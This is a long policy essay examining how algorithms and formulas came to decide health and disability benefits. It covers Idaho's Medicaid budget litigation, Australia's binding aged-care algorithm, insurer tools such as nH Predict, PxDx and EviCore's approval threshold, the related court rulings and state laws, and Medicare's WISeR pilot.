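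Participants who sued after budgets fell in 2011 alleged cuts of as much as 42 percent, Courthouse News reported. According to the ACLU, whose lawyers represented them, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The judge ordered the state to disclose it and blocked the cuts.

Once the plaintiffs could examine the formula, they found that the data behind it were poor. The state had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had incomplete claims, Medicaid numbers that matched nobody, or impossible figures, including a $24 million budget for one person. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, or 21 percent of the original 3,512.

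Idaho argued that 733 records were enough for statistical significance, but a large enough sample can still be unrepresentative. A change in record-keeping left the region around Caldwell with far fewer records than its population warranted. The remaining records may also have contained unnoticed errors. If some of a person's claims were missing, her support would appear to cost less than it did, which would lower other people's budgets.

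Idaho's own officials estimated that the formula set budgets too low for 10 to 15 percent of participants, or 360 to 540 people. The state replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Judge B. Lynn Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics". Similarly, an unbiased forecast can leave half of patients with too little care.

The state had once let people ask an official to reconsider the formula's figure. Reviewers raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered, and the state then abolished the process. Like an overturn rate, this figure probably overstates the errors among all participants, but it is consistent with the officials' estimate. If a quarter of participants had asked, about 15 percent of all participants would have had their budgets raised.

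Nobody had checked how many budgets were too small, and the state had not recalculated the formula each year, although it knew it should. Appeals were a poor substitute for these checks. An official could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which neither the legislature nor the department had defined, and the department gave no reasons when it refused. Participants could not use the assessment booklet as evidence at a hearing, even though a few points on the assessment could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Of the participants, 859 had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them.

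Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated their constitutional right to due process. This went further than the Arkansas rulings, since better notice alone would not have fixed the violation. He did not ban formulas, and he rejected the argument that Idaho had to ignore its budget limits. He ordered the state to improve the formula with the plaintiffs' lawyers and test it regularly. The state also had to define "health and safety", explain its refusals and find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut.

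Idaho still has no replacement. The parties settled, and the state chose a new assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale, whose publisher would not let participants see the manual. A magistrate judge ruled in 2023 that withholding the manual during appeals "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reported, and the publisher stopped working with the state. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, though Judge Winmill called part of its defence a close call and credited it with serious efforts. The department told legislators in January 2026 that it was back to "square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's copy of *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). In October it posted information about a pilot of another assessment, which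 it calls LON.

### Australia: a level the assessor must accept

Australia adopted a binding formula for a much larger group of people. Its Support at Home programme began on 1 November 2025 and pays for home help at eight funding levels (HelloCare, 2025). An assessor records an older person's health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm assigns the level. According to papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the algorithm first classifies what the person can do, then classifies how well existing help meets her needs, and finally adjusts for factors that complicate her care. Regulations set out the first two steps but omit the regression equations for the third.

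Assessors may not change the level. In talking points written for the launch, the department told assessment organisations that staff "must" accept the result for ongoing home support, because the regulations do not allow any other classification. Assessors may override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. The software prompts them for a reason, and the department said it would monitor overrides and, as part of managing the organisations' contracts, raise with them any that broke the guidance.

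Guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the result, according to HelloCare. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported that, according to officials at a Senate hearing, the government had decided to remove that power about a year earlier, before the 2024–25 budget.

The department's consultants, Taylor Fry, had also assumed that a person might keep the final say. The firm reviewed data from 22,002 trial assessments in 2023 to judge whether they were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding decisions. It advised running the system for a period without affecting anyone's funding, and did not examine whether the algorithm would be good enough to replace a human decision-maker. It also found that assessors had rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, so the early data contained little about people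 with dementia.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) says the Ombudsman found that assessors have no legal power to override a result, and recommended a law letting them do so when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The investigation did not test how often the results were wrong. The department had published information about the algorithm three weeks earlier, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could reproduce a result from that information.

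The government has made smaller changes. It now lets assessors reopen an assessment and amend the answers. Critics quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* call this a workaround. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithm should report in the first half of that year. HelloCare (2026) reported that an opposition senator, Anne Ruston, has a bill to restore the override. According to a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house.

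*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, and that the committee's interim report blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The algorithm cannot be the only cause of the delays, because the Australian National Audit Office counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, the month before the algorithm's results became binding.

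An older person who disagrees with the level, or a registered supporter acting for them, has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. If the assessment contains an error, the official who approved the level must request a correction within 42 days of the decision.

### Testing the case for removing discretion

The best argument for a binding formula is equal treatment. Two people with the same needs should get the same help whichever nurse visits, and professionals do judge similar cases differently, as the tonsil operations in Vermont showed. A right to override could also favour families who argue well. The Australian department says its approach gives people with similar needs the same funding, though it does not say in its talking points how much assessors had differed before.

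A formula guarantees two people the same result only if assessors enter the same answers for them, and assessors still have to judge how much help someone needs in the shower. The department acknowledges this when it attributes wrong results to assessors' entries, as it did in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. If the entries are often wrong, people with the same needs are already getting different levels of support. Persuasive families also keep their advantage when the override is removed, because someone still has to request a review. In Idaho, it was harder for a person without a guardian or relatives to appeal than to have an assessor correct the figure during a visit.

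A formula that treats everyone by the same rules can also repeat the same error, as when it leaves out diabetes and so misjudges the needs of diabetics. It is unclear whether Australia's algorithm has faults of this kind. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that there are no studies of how well the combined assessment predicts the services people use or what happens to them. It also notes that experts disagree even with well-developed tools, so an assessor's objection doesn't prove that the level is wrong. The department could learn more by having assessors record the level they would have chosen, without changing anyone's funding, and then following the people for whom that level differed from the algorithm's.

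Governments also want to control spending, and Winmill accepted that they may, but they can limit the total without forbidding every exception. By one Idaho estimate, 15 percent of people had budgets that were too small. If assessors raised each of those budgets by 30 percent, and budgets were similar in size, total spending would rise by 4.5 percent. The state could cover this by setting everyone's starting budget about 4 percent lower. If assessors instead raised 40 percent of budgets by the same proportion, spending would rise by 12 percent, so a cap on the total value of exceptions would be sensible.

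Idaho's attempt to control costs with an untested formula backfired. Until a new system is ready, each participant's budget stays at its highest level since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The state also had to pay more than $500,000 of the plaintiffs' legal fees.

### Forbidden and permitted overrides

A written ban on overriding a formula is easier to challenge than a habit of never overriding it. Idaho applied one formula to everyone, so Winmill could let all the participants sue together. Australia's Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026 and had established by October that assessors could not change the result. In the Minnesota case, naviHealth's staff could formally depart from the estimate, and after three years the parties are still arguing about whether nH Predict decided anything. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues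 (2024), who wrote recommendations for the US government on automated decisions, argue that letting people contest decisions also helps agencies find systemic errors. In both American states, lawsuits uncovered faults that the agencies had missed.

Being able to identify the rule did not bring a quick remedy, though. Idaho has spent ten years looking for a sound replacement, and Australians assessed in December 2026 still get whatever level the algorithm assigns. A formal right for staff to depart from the estimate can help an individual patient more than knowing the rule does. A naviHealth coordinator who thinks Mrs. Dolan needs another week can approve it herself, while an Australian assessor who thinks a client's level is too low can only look for an answer in the assessment to change.

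That gives assessors a reason to distort the answers until the level looks right to them. The person may then get suitable help, but the record will overstate her disability, and the department uses such records to refine the algorithm. If assessors could openly override the formula and state their reason, the answers would stay accurate and the records would show where clinicians and the formula disagree.

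Passing Ruston's bill might not be enough to produce such overrides. The department already handles overrides outside its guidance through contract management, and the organisations that employ the assessors depend on those contracts, worth $1.5 billion over five years. If officials kept questioning organisations whose staff often overrode the tool, assessors would have good reason not to override it, even if the law allowed them to.

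## The steps by which an estimate becomes binding, and the rules meant to stop them

Unlike the Australian government, American insurers rarely forbid their staff to depart from an estimate. Staff might still follow it nearly every time because of how insurers schedule reviews, record decisions, measure reviewers and pay contractors. Few patients appeal, and when one sues, the court often defers to the insurer. Since 2024, Medicare and several states have adopted rules on software in coverage decisions, but each rule affects only some of these steps.

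### The estimate becomes the default date

Once a coordinator has planned Mrs. Dolan's discharge around an estimate of 16 days, the arrangements have to be changed if she stays longer but not if her coverage ends on day 16.

David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a group that helps patients with such denials, told Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters who investigated nH Predict, that the companies call the algorithm suggestive but "it ends up being a hard-and-fast rule" that they try to follow. His group hears from patients who lost coverage, not from those whose coordinators set the estimate aside, so its experience cannot show how common the practice is.

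Medicare has a rule aimed at this step. Since January 2024, a Medicare Advantage plan has had to base each decision on the patient's own medical history, her physician's recommendations and her clinical notes. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to the plans, explains that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long Mrs. Dolan will stay but may not end her coverage based on the prediction alone. The plan must reassess her before it issues the notice, and it may end coverage only when she no longer needs the facility's level of care.

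The rule replaces the first-day forecast with an examination near the end of the stay. The plan may still schedule that examination for the predicted day, and the memo's guidance on algorithms does not call for plans to report how often reviews on that day extend coverage.

The memo also rules out an algorithm that determines coverage from "a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history". Tools like nH Predict use both, so a company can argue that its estimate is already based on the individual patient. The memo does not specify how much of the patient's record a tool must use.

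Its limits on criteria are clearer. A plan may write its own criteria only where traditional Medicare's are incomplete. It must post them on a free public website and support them with widely used treatment guidelines or strong studies, such as large randomized trials. Software may not apply unpublished criteria or change the published ones over time. The ban on changes matters for machine-learned tools because retraining a model can change which patients it flags without anyone rewriting a guideline.

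### Departing from the estimate takes a written reason

Following a rule is often less work than departing from it. Assessors using Australia's assessment software are prompted for a reason only when they override its result. *Rules of Medical Necessity* (Monahan and Schwarcz, 2022) describes a more common arrangement at United Behavioral Health, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages mental health benefits. A "care advocate" compared each request with the company's guidelines. Requests that did not meet them went to a peer reviewer, a physician or psychologist who also had to follow the guidelines. The reviewer could typically write a full explanation of a denial in about 30 minutes.

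A reviewer can refuse care by citing a guideline the patient does not meet, but a reviewer who thinks the guideline is wrong for that patient has to find wording in it that allows approval. Monahan and Schwarcz acknowledge that some criteria leave room for this, such as those that depend on whether a patient might harm herself. It is unclear how much the extra effort affects decisions, because no one appears to have measured how often reviewers would depart from a guideline if approving and refusing care took the same paperwork.

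It is reasonable to require a written reason for an exception. Meehl wanted a high threshold for exceptions, and the reason lets someone check them later. But a reviewer who ends Mrs. Dolan's coverage on day 16 may not have to explain why day 16 is right for her.

Medicare comes close to correcting this, because the plan bears the burden of proof if a patient appeals the end of her coverage. Patients who do not appeal get only the standard notice. Federal rules for employer and individual insurance require insurers to give the reasons for a denial and to disclose any internal guideline they relied on, or offer a copy. An insurer can largely meet that requirement by citing the guideline, without showing whether it suits the patient.

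### Managers measure staff against it

NaviHealth's reported target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted days is the most direct example of managers using an estimate to judge staff. Other companies measure agreement or speed. UBH audited its peer reviewers for "inter-rater reliability", meaning whether different reviewers reached the same answer on the same file. Such audits are a reasonable check on arbitrary decisions, but they cannot detect an error in the guideline all the reviewers apply.

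Suppose the guideline gives the wrong answer for ten patients in every 100. If a reviewer notices five of them and approves their care while her colleagues follow the guideline every time, she will agree with them on only 95 files. The audit will score her below a less accurate reviewer who notices none and agrees on all 100.

Federal regulations for employer and individual plans bar insurers from rewarding the people who decide claims and appeals for being likely to support denials. A bonus for matching the guideline or the predicted length of stay may have the same effect, but it is not formally a bonus for denials. Medicare's guidance on algorithms does not mention staff targets.

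### Workload leaves no time for a real check

The health insurer Cigna has a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which compares each bill with a list of the conditions for which the company accepts a given test or treatment. It applies these simple criteria and does not predict anything. If the diagnosis is not on the list, the bill goes to a medical director for denial. Using internal records, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

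At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims took physicians about 100 hours in total. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Spending one minute on each would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many such cases they had handled.

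Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It said the allegation that its doctors could reject bills without examining them was "incorrect", but declined to explain further. It also said that these reviews take place after the patient has received the service, so they do not deny anyone care.

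The last point is fair, although the patient still gets the bill and her physician may hesitate to order the test again. The company's claim that it built the system for faster payment fits poorly with its own documents. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating. It added the test to the PxDx list after estimating in a presentation that doing so would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

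Alan Muney, the physician who developed PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Processing a denial by hand could cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often paid small bills, including some for tests that did patients no good. PxDx removed that cost, which had also protected patients whose small claims were valid but did not match the list.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, was one such patient. His doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though documenting one would have required a test. An outside reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test.

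Every PxDx denial carried a physician's signature, so a law that requires one would not have stopped them. A signature does identify someone whom a regulator or licensing board can hold responsible. Some states require more than a signature. Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with the state's requirement of an objective and flexible review. Medicare's requirement to consider each patient's record also rules out refusing medically necessary care in batches without reading the records. But neither rule sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, and experiments in which people check AI advice raise doubts about how many errors even an unhurried reviewer would catch.

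### Contractors earn more by saving more

Cigna also owns EviCore, a contractor that reviews requests for scans, cancer treatment, heart procedures and other specialised care. More than 100 insurers use it, and their plans cover about 100 million people. In a later investigation, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described an EviCore algorithm that some insiders called "the dial". It scores each request by its estimated chance of approval, such as 95 percent. Requests that score above a threshold are approved automatically, and the rest go to nurses and doctors. Only a doctor can deny a request.

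Five former employees said that EviCore could raise the threshold to send more requests for review, which led to more denials. Suppose that, of 1,000 requests, 700 score 95 percent or higher, 200 score between 75 and 95 percent and average 85, and 100 score below 75 and average 50. If the scores are accurate, the result depends heavily on the threshold.

| Requests that go to review | Requests reviewed | Denials |
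|---|---|---|
| Those scoring below 75% | 100 | 50 |
| Those scoring below 95% | 300 | 80 |

Denials rise by 60 percent, although no one has changed a guideline or told a doctor to be stricter. Unless EviCore hires more reviewers, each reviewer also has a third as much time per request. The 30 extra denials could all be correct, in which case the lower threshold was letting unnecessary care through. The objection is that EviCore reportedly moved the threshold for reasons unrelated to patients' needs. Former employees said that it sometimes raised the threshold, without clients' knowledge, when it was not saving enough to justify its contracts, and lowered it when doctors or employers complained about too many refusals.

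Under some contracts, known as "risk" contracts, EviCore takes over paying the claims. If an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore spends less, EviCore keeps the difference or shares it with the insurer. EviCore's sales staff promised insurers a return of three dollars for every dollar they spent.

Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that the company uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, and that the teams who develop them work separately from the reviewers. EviCore also said that it applies the same guidelines for every client, and that missing information is the most common reason for a denial. Even if all of that is true, moving the threshold could still have raised the number of denials, because it changes which requests a doctor sees without changing the guidelines.

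From 2021, EviCore refused almost 20 percent of requests in Arkansas in full or in part, while Medicare Advantage plans refused about 7 percent in 2022. This is weak evidence that EviCore refused too many, because it handles expensive specialised care and Medicare Advantage plans review many other kinds of request.

The rules on algorithms barely apply to this arrangement. Laws that forbid software to deny care do not cover software that only approves it and sends the rest to manual review. Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner of California, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to break any standard. He was more troubled by contracts that reward a reviewer for cutting payments, because the law requires objective evaluation. Medicare's memo makes a plan responsible for ensuring that its software follows the rules, but does not restrict how the plan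 pays a contractor. Medicare pays contractors a share of the savings in its WISeR pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization.

### Few patients appeal, so errors do not return as corrections

Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 17,800 denials of the nerve test in a year would lead to about 890 appeals. Even if Cigna lost every appeal, about 16,900 denials would stand, whether or not they were right. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, said that from a cost perspective it made sense for an insurer to deny everything and see which claims came back on appeal.

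After the 2023 reporting, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna that about 80 percent of prior authorization denials were overturned on appeal. According to ProPublica, she argued that if those figures were typical of Cigna's own appeals, PxDx was leaving patients with bills the company should have paid. Her inference has the same weakness as the 90 percent error rate alleged against nH Predict, because both rely on denials that were appealed. But Cigna can't know its error rate unless it also checks denials that nobody appealed.

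A successful appeal may also change nothing for the next patient. Monahan and Schwarcz explain that an outside reviewer's decision settles only that case. In an earlier study they cite, most insurers said they had not changed their policies on weight-loss surgery after losing such cases. An insurer need not rewrite a criterion after every reversal, since one reversal can reflect an unusual patient, but repeated reversals on the same point are much harder to dismiss.

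Some physicians stop requesting a test after it is refused. In late 2021 EviCore twice refused a heart catheter examination for Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder in Ohio with shortness of breath and swollen feet. His doctor then ordered a stress test, which costs about $315, compared with $3,500 for the catheter examination. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after the stress test. ProPublica consulted four cardiology experts. Three thought the original request was appropriate, and one would have started with the stress test. No one can say whether the catheter examination would have saved him, and ProPublica did not report whether the dial played any part.

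In Vermont, requests to EviCore for heart scans fell by 38 percent in a little over a year. An EviCore executive attributed such falls to the sentinel effect, saying doctors were making fewer inappropriate requests. Doctors said legitimate requests had become too hard to pursue. Either explanation could account for the fall, so the figure alone doesn't show which is right.

Medicare's appeal rules help only the patients who use them. CMS also requires each plan to have a committee that reviews its prior authorization policies every year. The committee must consider traditional Medicare's coverage rules and current clinical guidelines, but the regulation does not explicitly require it to consider overturned denials. Adding that requirement would be a small change, and would show the people who write the policies some of the errors that appeals reveal.

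### Courts defer to insurers

Cupp's daughter sued UnitedHealthcare and EviCore, but her lawyer later dropped both companies from the suit. Cupp had insurance through an employer that funded its own plan. Lawsuits against such plans go to federal court under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which covers most benefits that private employers provide. An insurer that loses there owes the cost of the treatment but no punitive damages.

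Under the basic rule the U.S. Supreme Court set in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), a judge decides afresh whether a plan owes a benefit, unless the plan's documents expressly give its administrator discretion to decide. If they do, the judge asks only whether the administrator abused that discretion. Firestone's plan had no such clause, so the company did not get the lenient standard. But the ruling gave other employers a reason to add the clause, and Monahan and Schwarcz report that lenient review is now the norm in disputes over employer plans.

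In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered insurers that both decide claims and pay them. Wanda Glenn, who had a serious heart condition, had worked for Sears, whose disability plan MetLife insured. MetLife encouraged her to seek federal disability benefits on the ground that she could do no work at all. She won, and MetLife received three-quarters of the back payments. It then refused to continue its own benefits, saying she could do desk work.

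The justices held that MetLife had a conflict of interest, but that a judge should treat the conflict as one factor among several and still defer to the insurer. The conflict counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for little if the insurer separates the people who decide claims from those who manage its finances. Glenn kept her lower-court victory because MetLife's inconsistency and selective use of medical reports also counted against it.

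One reason for deferring was the number of cases. The justices cited an estimate that employer plans denied health claims to 1.9 million people a year. Federal courts then received about 257,500 civil suits a year in total. If one in ten people denied claims had sued, that total would have risen by almost three-quarters.

Judges have also made expensive mistakes by overruling insurers. In several prominent cases in the 1990s, courts made insurers pay for high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for breast cancer. Later studies found that this worked no better than cheaper treatments. Legal scholars advised insurers to write specific conditions into their contracts instead of relying on broad terms such as "medically necessary", which courts interpreted in the patient's favour.

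### Criteria become part of the contract

Insurers took the advice. Monahan and Schwarcz examined 180 policies from the leading insurers in 45 states. Sixty-one incorporated a full set of medical criteria by reference, which made a document on the insurer's website part of the contract. Another 112 included criteria for particular kinds of care, and only five neither contained such criteria nor authorised the insurer to write them. Referring to a separate document lets an insurer keep up with medical research without rewriting thousands of policies, but it also lets the insurer change the terms of coverage mid-contract.

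Monahan and Schwarcz use weight-loss surgery to show what patients lose when a policy replaces "medically necessary" with a fixed cutoff. Suppose a patient has diabetes and a body mass index of 38. If her policy covers "medically necessary" care, she can argue on appeal that her diabetes makes the surgery necessary, and the insurer has to consult a suitable medical expert. If the policy covers surgery only above an index of 40, the appeal turns only on whether her index is above 40. Outside reviewers usually cannot order coverage that the contract excludes, and might not be able to take the case at all. Monahan and Schwarcz found clear authority for outside reviewers to disregard such a clause only in Minnesota.

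The most direct response to *Firestone* is to restrict the clauses that give insurers discretion, which 22 states had done by 2020. Those laws do not protect people in plans that employers fund themselves. They also do little about a criterion written into the contract, because a judge who decides the case afresh will normally enforce the contract's terms.

Mrs. Dolan is better protected here because she is in Medicare Advantage. ERISA does not govern her plan, and the 2024 rule bars the plan from using criteria stricter than traditional Medicare's to deny basic Medicare benefits, whatever its plan documents say.

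### Wit v. United Behavioral Health

A class action against UBH tested whether patients can challenge criteria that an insurer wrote to suit its own finances. The plans required care to be consistent with generally accepted standards, and UBH judged requests by its own guidelines. After a trial, Joseph Spero, a federal magistrate judge in California, ruled for the patients in 2019. He found that the guidelines stressed acute symptoms and crises and neglected the underlying illness. UBH had given finance department representatives key roles in writing the guidelines.

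This exposes a gap in the *Glenn* approach. An insurer can keep its finance staff away from individual claims, as the justices suggested, and still let them influence the criteria. If a reviewer then applies those criteria honestly, there will be no sign of bias in any patient's file.

In 2020 Spero ordered UBH to reconsider about 67,000 claims from 50,000 patients, half of them children, according to The Kennedy Forum, a mental health advocacy group that supported the patients. The Ninth Circuit reversed much of the judgment in three successive rulings. The last, *Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), held that meeting accepted standards was only one condition for coverage, so the plans did not require UBH to cover everything that met them. The court also held that the class was too broad because it included people whose denials might not have been based on any of the disputed passages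 in the guidelines, much as the class in *Batas* had included people who might not have needed the refused care.

The claim that UBH had breached its duty of loyalty survived. In the Northern District of California's *Amended Remedies Order* (February 2026), Spero declared that UBH's financial interests had tainted the guidelines and that the breach was "willful and systematic". He permanently barred UBH from using them to decide whether care met accepted standards. For five years, any criteria it adopts for that purpose must accurately reflect those standards. The case began in 2014, but no past claims will be reconsidered, so the ruling protects only future patients.

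One of the accepted standards that Spero identified is that clinicians should err on the side of caution when in doubt and choose the higher level of care. UBH's guidelines instead moved patients to a lower level whenever that was safe, even if it was likely to be less effective. UBH thus weighed the risks of too little and too much care differently, and did so on its members' behalf without telling them.

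Connecticut, Illinois, Rhode Island and Texas already required insurers to use particular criteria for addiction treatment, or in some cases equivalent ones. Spero found that UBH had broken all four states' laws and had knowingly made false statements to Connecticut's regulators about how its guidelines compared with the required criteria. Even with such a law, a regulator may depend on the insurer to describe its guidelines truthfully.

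### State laws on software and denials

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, became a model for laws on AI in coverage decisions. It requires an insurer's software to use the patient's own clinical information, not group data alone, and bars the software itself from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers must also review how their tools perform and let the state inspect them.

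Other states have taken narrower or broader approaches.

| Law | In force from | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A qualified clinician, not software, decides on medical necessity | How many files the clinician handles, and which ones the software sends |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Whether choosing requests for review counts as partly making the denial |
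| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Conditions similar to California's, and reports to the regulator on the use of AI in denials | Targets for staff and payment of contractors |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial, and insurers must disclose its use | How much weight it may have alongside a brief human check |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each medical denial individually, using independent judgment | How long the review must take |

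Read literally, the California and Arizona laws would forbid Cigna's batch denials in the plans they cover, because a physician who has not opened a file has not considered the patient's history. They do much less to stop a physician from spending two minutes on the file and agreeing with the software. None of the five laws limits caseloads, bars managers from measuring staff against an estimate, or prevents an insurer from paying a contractor out of savings. The laws help patients who do not appeal only by making the first decision more careful.

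Maryland's reporting requirement could be more useful than its restrictions. If regulators can compare denials that involved AI with those that did not, they can look for patterns that a single appeal does not reveal. The comparison would need care because insurers may use AI for some kinds of requests and not others, and would decide for themselves what counts as using it.

These laws also cover fewer people than their wording suggests. ERISA generally exempts self-funded employer plans from state insurance law, and federal rather than state law governs most of what Medicare Advantage plans do. The California statute would not protect Mrs. Dolan even if she lived in California.

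### Federal moves to displace state laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding one requires a court ruling or an act of Congress.

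State insurance laws would be harder for federal law to displace than most. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally does not override state insurance regulation unless it specifically concerns insurance, so a general ban on state AI laws might not affect SB 1120. Arizona's law is safer still because it requires the medical director to exercise independent judgment whether the recommendation comes from a model, a nurse or a printed guideline. Such a rule also avoids arguments over whether a tool like PxDx, which is little more than a list, counts as artificial intelligence.

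In late 2024 CMS proposed adding explicit safeguards on AI to the Medicare Advantage regulations, but it left them out of the final rule in April 2025, after the change of administration. The 2024 requirement to base decisions on individual circumstances did not depend on that proposal. A House bill on prior authorization had cleared committee 42 to 0 and had nearly 300 co-sponsors, according to a guide from AcademyHealth (2026), an association of health policy researchers.

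### What is known about enforcement

There is little public evidence that regulators have enforced the new rules on algorithms. DLA Piper's *CMS issues FAQ to Medicare Advantage organizations on new utilization management requirements* (2024), a law firm's note, alerted insurers to coming audits. Under CMS's *Audit Protocol and Data Request*, CMS would choose a list of services, and auditors would examine the plan's criteria for each one sampled and look for written records of its committee's decisions. These checks could catch an unpublished criterion, but they would not reveal a coordinator's target or a review that lasted a few seconds.

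Commenters on the planned audits told CMS that some plans were not following the rules on coverage decisions and appeals, and that plans made their criteria hard to find. In its *Response to comments (60-day)*, CMS treated requests for stronger regulations as out of scope. The commenters may have had their own interests, but the inspector general found that nursing facility denial rates varied widely, which also suggests uneven compliance.

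The consequences in older cases were sometimes small. Connecticut's insurance regulator examined 196 EviCore files, found more than 77 violations and fined the company $16,000 in 2024, or about $200 per violation, which is less than the price of Cupp's stress test. In 2018 a CMS audit found that outdated EviCore cancer guidelines had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients of another insurer, and EviCore retrained its staff. A rival contractor, now called Carelon, settled a private lawsuit for $13 million in 2022 without admitting fault. The plaintiffs alleged that it had set its fax machines to accept only five to ten pages and then refused longer requests for lack of documentation.

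An insurer that weighs a $200 fine against the savings from a denial has little financial reason to change. Regulators could raise the fines, but they would also have to find the violations. The evidence of most of the steps that make an estimate binding is in scorecards, contracts, threshold settings and the timing of reviews, which seldom appear in patients' files. In the Minnesota case against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs needed a court order to obtain the performance reviews of naviHealth's coordinators. A regulator with the power to inspect could ask for the same records every year.

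## Medicare's WISeR pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization

On 1 January 2026, CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It checks certain procedures in traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed advance approval, and is due to run until the end of 2031. Six technology companies, one for each state, review requests for approval with the help of AI. In March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for Medicare's records of the pilot, and it published about 1,800 pages of them in September and October. They are the fullest public account so far of how AI-assisted review works in practice.

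### The listed procedures and Medicare's case

The first year covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections near the spine for back pain, cement injections for cracked vertebrae, fusion of bones in the neck, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, several implanted nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), the agency wanted procedures that already had published coverage rules and that other insurers already reviewed. It left out emergencies and tried to leave out care that would be risky to delay.

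Traditional Medicare pays for each service, which rewards doctors for doing more. CMS cites estimates that waste makes up about 25 percent of American health spending, but that figure covers much more than unnecessary procedures. MedPAC, counting only a limited list of low-value services, estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on them in 2022. Even the higher figure is about 0.6 percent of Medicare's total spending of $1.03 trillion in 2023, although that total includes Medicare Advantage.

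CMS also wants to stop fraud. It cites a study that linked as many as 6,700 premature deaths to treatment by providers whom the government later prosecuted. Reviewing records in advance may deter some such providers, but one willing to bill for useless treatment may also be willing to write notes that satisfy the rules.

Several of the listed procedures have weak evidence of benefit. In a 2002 trial of 180 patients with arthritic knees, Bruce Moseley and colleagues found that washing out the joint or trimming damaged tissue worked no better than sham surgery. Two trials in 2009 found that cement injections for cracked vertebrae relieved pain no better than a sham procedure, but a 2016 trial limited to fractures less than six weeks old found a benefit. For spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, a 2014 trial of 400 patients found that adding a steroid to an injected anaesthetic gave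 little or no extra relief. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease has good support from randomized trials, so a reviewer mainly has to check whether it suits the patient.

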